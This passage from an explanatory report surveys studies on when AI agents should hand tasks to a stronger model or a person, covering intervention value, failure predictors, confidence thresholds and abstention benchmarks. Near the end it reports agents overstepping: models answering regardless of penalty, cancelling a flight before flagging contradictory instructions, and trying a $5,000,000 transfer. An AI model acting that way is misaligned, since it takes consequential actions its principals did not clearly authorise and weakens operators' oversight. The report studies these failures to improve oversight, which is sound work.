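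Zhang, Shen and colleagues didn't use a language model in these experiments. They generated the errors from probability distributions and assumed how well each check works, so the results compare ways of allocating checks and don't show how much harm CASEL would prevent in a company. When they halved the checks' effectiveness, the share of CASEL's runs that were harmful rose to 21.0%. Halving the estimated consequences raised it to 18.8%. A forgotten trigger like the shop's could cause a much larger underestimate of the consequences.

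The simulation also shows how much data a guarantee needs. With 40,000 labelled runs, CASEL's procedure couldn't certify an average harm per direct action below 0.014, although the true figure at that setting was 0.0035. With four times as many runs, the lowest limit it could reliably certify fell to 0.009.

### When stepping in makes things worse

Real interventions sometimes turn a success into a failure, a possibility this section has so far left out. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail, and intervened whenever the model predicted failure. They either undid the agent's last action so that it could try again or added a warning to its instructions.

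The predictor performed very well on new tasks, with an AUROC of 0.94, but stepping in with warnings lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate on HotpotQA from 64% to 38.5% even under the best setting. The same warnings had no effect on GLM-4.7's success rate under the best setting and lowered it by up to 4 points under the others.

If d is the share of successful runs that the intervention spoils, and p and r now refer to whole runs, the success rate changes by

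r(1 − p) − dp.

Intervening in an agent's runs raises its success rate only if its failure rate is above d ÷ (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs the intervention rescues and d is the share of successful runs it spoils. Vasudev and colleagues suggest measuring r and d on 50 tasks before using an intervention. For Qwen-3-8B in the household simulation ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test of 202 tasks the best setting raised its success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

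Fifty tasks are enough to detect a very harmful effect like MiniMax's, but not to measure a small one. At a failure rate of 89%, the operator has only about five successful runs from which to estimate d, unless they repeat the tasks.

### The value of stepping in

Two agents can be equally likely to fail and still need different responses. Suppose both are looking for a mug in a simulated house, and each has an 82% chance of failing. One is searching the wrong room but has plenty of steps left, so a stronger model could probably find the mug. The other has only one step left, which is too few for anyone to finish. The operator should hand the first task to the stronger model and give up on the second, but can't tell the two cases apart from the chance of failure alone.

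Intervention value is how much better the expected outcome is if someone steps in than if the agent continues. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, write it as

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h),

where h is everything that has happened so far and Q is the expected outcome of each choice after costs. In the simpler formula for reviews, it equals r(1 − p)L − D. That formula used one value of r for every case, whereas here the chance of a rescue can differ from one moment to the next.

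Ordinary logs can't reveal this value, because they record only the choice that somebody made. Zhang, Wan and colleagues got around this by replaying runs in simulated environments:

1. Record an agent's run and choose a point in it.
2. Repeat the agent's actions up to that point, and check that the environment responds in the same way.
3. From there, try each option separately: let the agent continue, hand over to an expert, or quit.
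4. Record how each option turns out, after costs. Quitting always scores zero.
5. Train a controller to choose among the options using only what it would know at that point.

The replays are needed only for training. Afterwards, the controller makes its choice without trying anything out.

#### Changing what the controller learns to predict

To test whether this information matters, they trained controllers that differed only in what each one predicted. All of them used the same 26 features of the run and the same kind of decision rule. The table shows each controller's regret on ALFWorld, which is how much worse its chosen option was than the best one, on average.

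| What the controller learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will fail if it continues | 0.513 |
| How well continuing will turn out | 0.451 |
| Whether handing over will succeed | 0.124 |
| The difference between handing over and continuing | 0.152 |
| How well handing over will turn out | 0.094 |
| How well each of the two will turn out | 0.069 |

Learning about the handover instead of the agent's failure cut regret from 0.51 to 0.09. Using only the difference between acting and handing over did slightly worse, because that difference can be positive even when both options will turn out badly, so it can't show when to quit.

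Better calibration didn't reduce regret in a separate comparison. Platt scaling lowered the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, and that order didn't separate the cases the agent should hand over from those it should quit. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting was best in 48%, with the two kinds mixed all along the scale.

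#### Handing over to a real model

Those tests used an ideal expert, so Zhang, Wan and colleagues ran 300 new ALFWorld tasks in which the agents, small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, could hand over to GPT-5.4.

| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Hand over when it looks worthwhile | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

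The controller trained on handovers succeeded more often and asked for help less often. Handing every task to GPT-5.4 was worse than choosing which tasks to hand over, so GPT-5.4 wasn't always the better option.

The overall benefit was still small by the study's measure, which gives 1 point for a success, −1 for a failure and 0 for quitting, and subtracts small penalties. The better controller scored only 0.03 above a policy of quitting every task immediately, and the controller that relied on failure scores did worse than that policy. The study also can't show how much of the benefit came from better handovers and how much from giving up sooner on hopeless tasks.

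#### Where the gain is small

The advantage shrank or disappeared on other benchmarks. The last two rows cover school mathematics and questions that need several facts. In both, the only help available was having the same model check its own answer.

| Benchmark | Type of help | Regret with failure score | Regret when trained on interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Expert takes over | 0.506 | 0.110 |
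| ScienceWorld | Correct steps supplied | 0.245 | 0.169 |
| GSM8K | Same model checks | 0.423 | 0.394 |
| HotpotQA | Same model checks | 0.436 | 0.417 |

The difference on HotpotQA could be due to chance. When the available help is weak, there is little to gain from choosing well when to use it. To test whether this explained the small gains, Zhang, Wan and colleagues replaced the model's self-check with the correct answer. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which fits this explanation, but the gain on HotpotQA rose only from 0.043 to 0.052. On HotpotQA, the failure score may already have contained most of the information the controller needed.

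#### Retry, switch models or ask a person

A failure score is a poor guide to the kind of help an agent needs. A coding agent, for example, may fail because the task is too hard for any model, in which case a person might help. If the task is only too hard for this model, a stronger one might help, and if one attempt went badly, a second attempt might.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tested whether failure predictors can distinguish between a hard task, a weak model and a bad run. Predictors trained on runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified had an AUROC of about 0.62. A score that ignored the run and counted only how many of 16 other models had failed the same task had an AUROC of 0.92. Once task difficulty and the model's general ability were accounted for, reading the run did not measurably improve the predictions.

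Such an alarm mostly identifies hard tasks, where a retry is least likely to work. Retrying could still help in many other cases. In repeated runs of two older Llama models, chance differences between attempts accounted for 42% of the variation in outcomes, and task difficulty for 53%. Shi and Assunção found that the predictors could hardly identify the failures that a retry would fix. To learn which response works, an operator therefore has to record what happened after each retry, switch or handover.

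### The case for a simple threshold

Few companies can replay their agents' work hundreds of times. Collecting the alternative outcomes roughly doubled the computation in the ALFWorld study, although a quarter of the extra runs kept 92% of the benefit in a related test. The greater obstacle is that most business systems can't be replayed at all. For example, the shop can't close its customers' accounts, note their reactions, then go back and see what would have happened otherwise.

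A confidence threshold needs none of this. It costs almost nothing to apply, and anyone who later investigates a mistake can see the score, the threshold and the decision. It can also be the best possible rule. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied systems that pass a question from one model to a more expensive one. If s is the chance that the second model is right, the best rule is to hand over when

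s − p > c,

where c is the cost of asking, measured against the cost of an error. If s is the same for every question, this is just a threshold on p. For example, with s = 0.98 and c = 0.05, the first model should answer whenever p is at least 0.93.

The threshold fails when the second decider is a specialist. Suppose the agent is 60% sure about each of two requests. The first depends on what the shop means by "inactive", which a colleague in sales would get right 99% of the time. The second depends on how the database handles an old trigger, which the same colleague would get right only 40% of the time. The agent should hand over only the first, even though it is equally confident about both. Jitkrittum and colleagues also found that confidence alone can be a poor basis for deciding when to hand over if the labels are unreliable or the new cases differ from the training data.

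It therefore seems reasonable to start with a simple threshold for each type of action, based on its likely loss. In the CASEL simulation, multiplying the chance of an error by its consequence gave most of the benefit without any replays. The operator can then record what reviewers change, to estimate r for each type of action and learn which colleagues to ask about what. Training on intervention outcomes is worth the extra work when an agent does many similar tasks in an environment the operator can copy, and the success rate of the available help varies widely.

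These records include only the cases that the agent handed over, so an operator also needs to review a random sample of the actions the agent took alone.

### Can the agent apply the rule itself?

An operator could tell the agent the threshold and let it decide when to ask, but agents' actions often don't match the confidence they report. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

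In one experiment, models estimated the probability of a future event and could then bet up to $100 against a prediction market's odds. A model that estimates an event is 80% likely should bet on it if the market gives it 60%. Most of the models bet sensibly on a coin toss, so they understood the task. On real questions, each model bet on the side its own estimate favoured at most 79% of the time, and several did so less than half the time.

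In another experiment, the models had a search tool and were told to use it only when unsure. They were also told that its answers would be reliably correct. Most used it somewhat more often when their confidence was low, but for some the correlation between confidence and tool use was close to zero. Across the experiments, better calibration was only weakly correlated with more consistent behaviour (0.17 on average). A good calibration score therefore doesn't show that an agent will ask for help when it should.

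*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models become more cautious when the penalty for a mistake is larger. The models gained 1 point for a right answer, lost between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one, and scored zero for abstaining. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure. On very hard questions, the models answered nearly everything regardless of the penalty, even when told to use their confidence to decide.

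Having software, rather than the model, apply the threshold to the model's stated confidence improved every model's score. Under high penalties, GPT-5-mini's average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But enforcing the right threshold can't correct for an agent that is confident in a wrong answer, and every model still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering.

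There is also good evidence that models use an internal sense of confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. Its first-round confidence predicted whether it would abstain in the second round far better than the question's difficulty did. They also directly changed the internal activity associated with confidence in Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% of the time when they raised it.

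The models also responded when Kumaran and colleagues told them to abstain if their confidence was below a stated percentage, although Gemma needed a reworded instruction to do so reliably. An explicit threshold may be easier to follow than a penalty from which the model has to work out the threshold itself. Using confidence doesn't guarantee good decisions, though. When GPT-4o could abstain, it declined 57% of the questions and got 69% of the rest right, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question.

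#### Agents that should have stopped

These three studies mainly used questions with known answers. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could change things in simulated environments, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and should refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs in a single detail such as a missing value or a failed tool. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

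The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were best at detecting a missing necessary tool and worst at detecting conflicting evidence. Models that were better at completing tasks weren't reliably better at stopping.

The agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of such cases, compared with 61.8% when they only had to report information. In one example, a customer asked the agent to cancel and rebook a flight, but the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction. When the reason to stop emerged during the work, the agent had already seen it in a tool's response in 74% of the failures.

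Newer models may do better, since the study stopped at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. But these results are a good reason to have separate software apply the threshold, using a loss the operator sets for each tool. In one task, three models tried to transfer $5,000,000, and only the lack of money in the simulated account stopped them. If a wrong transfer loses the whole amount and a perfect review costs $5, the agent would have to be at least 99.9999% sure to act alone. No operator could collect enough cases to justify that much confidence, so a payment of this size should always go to a person.
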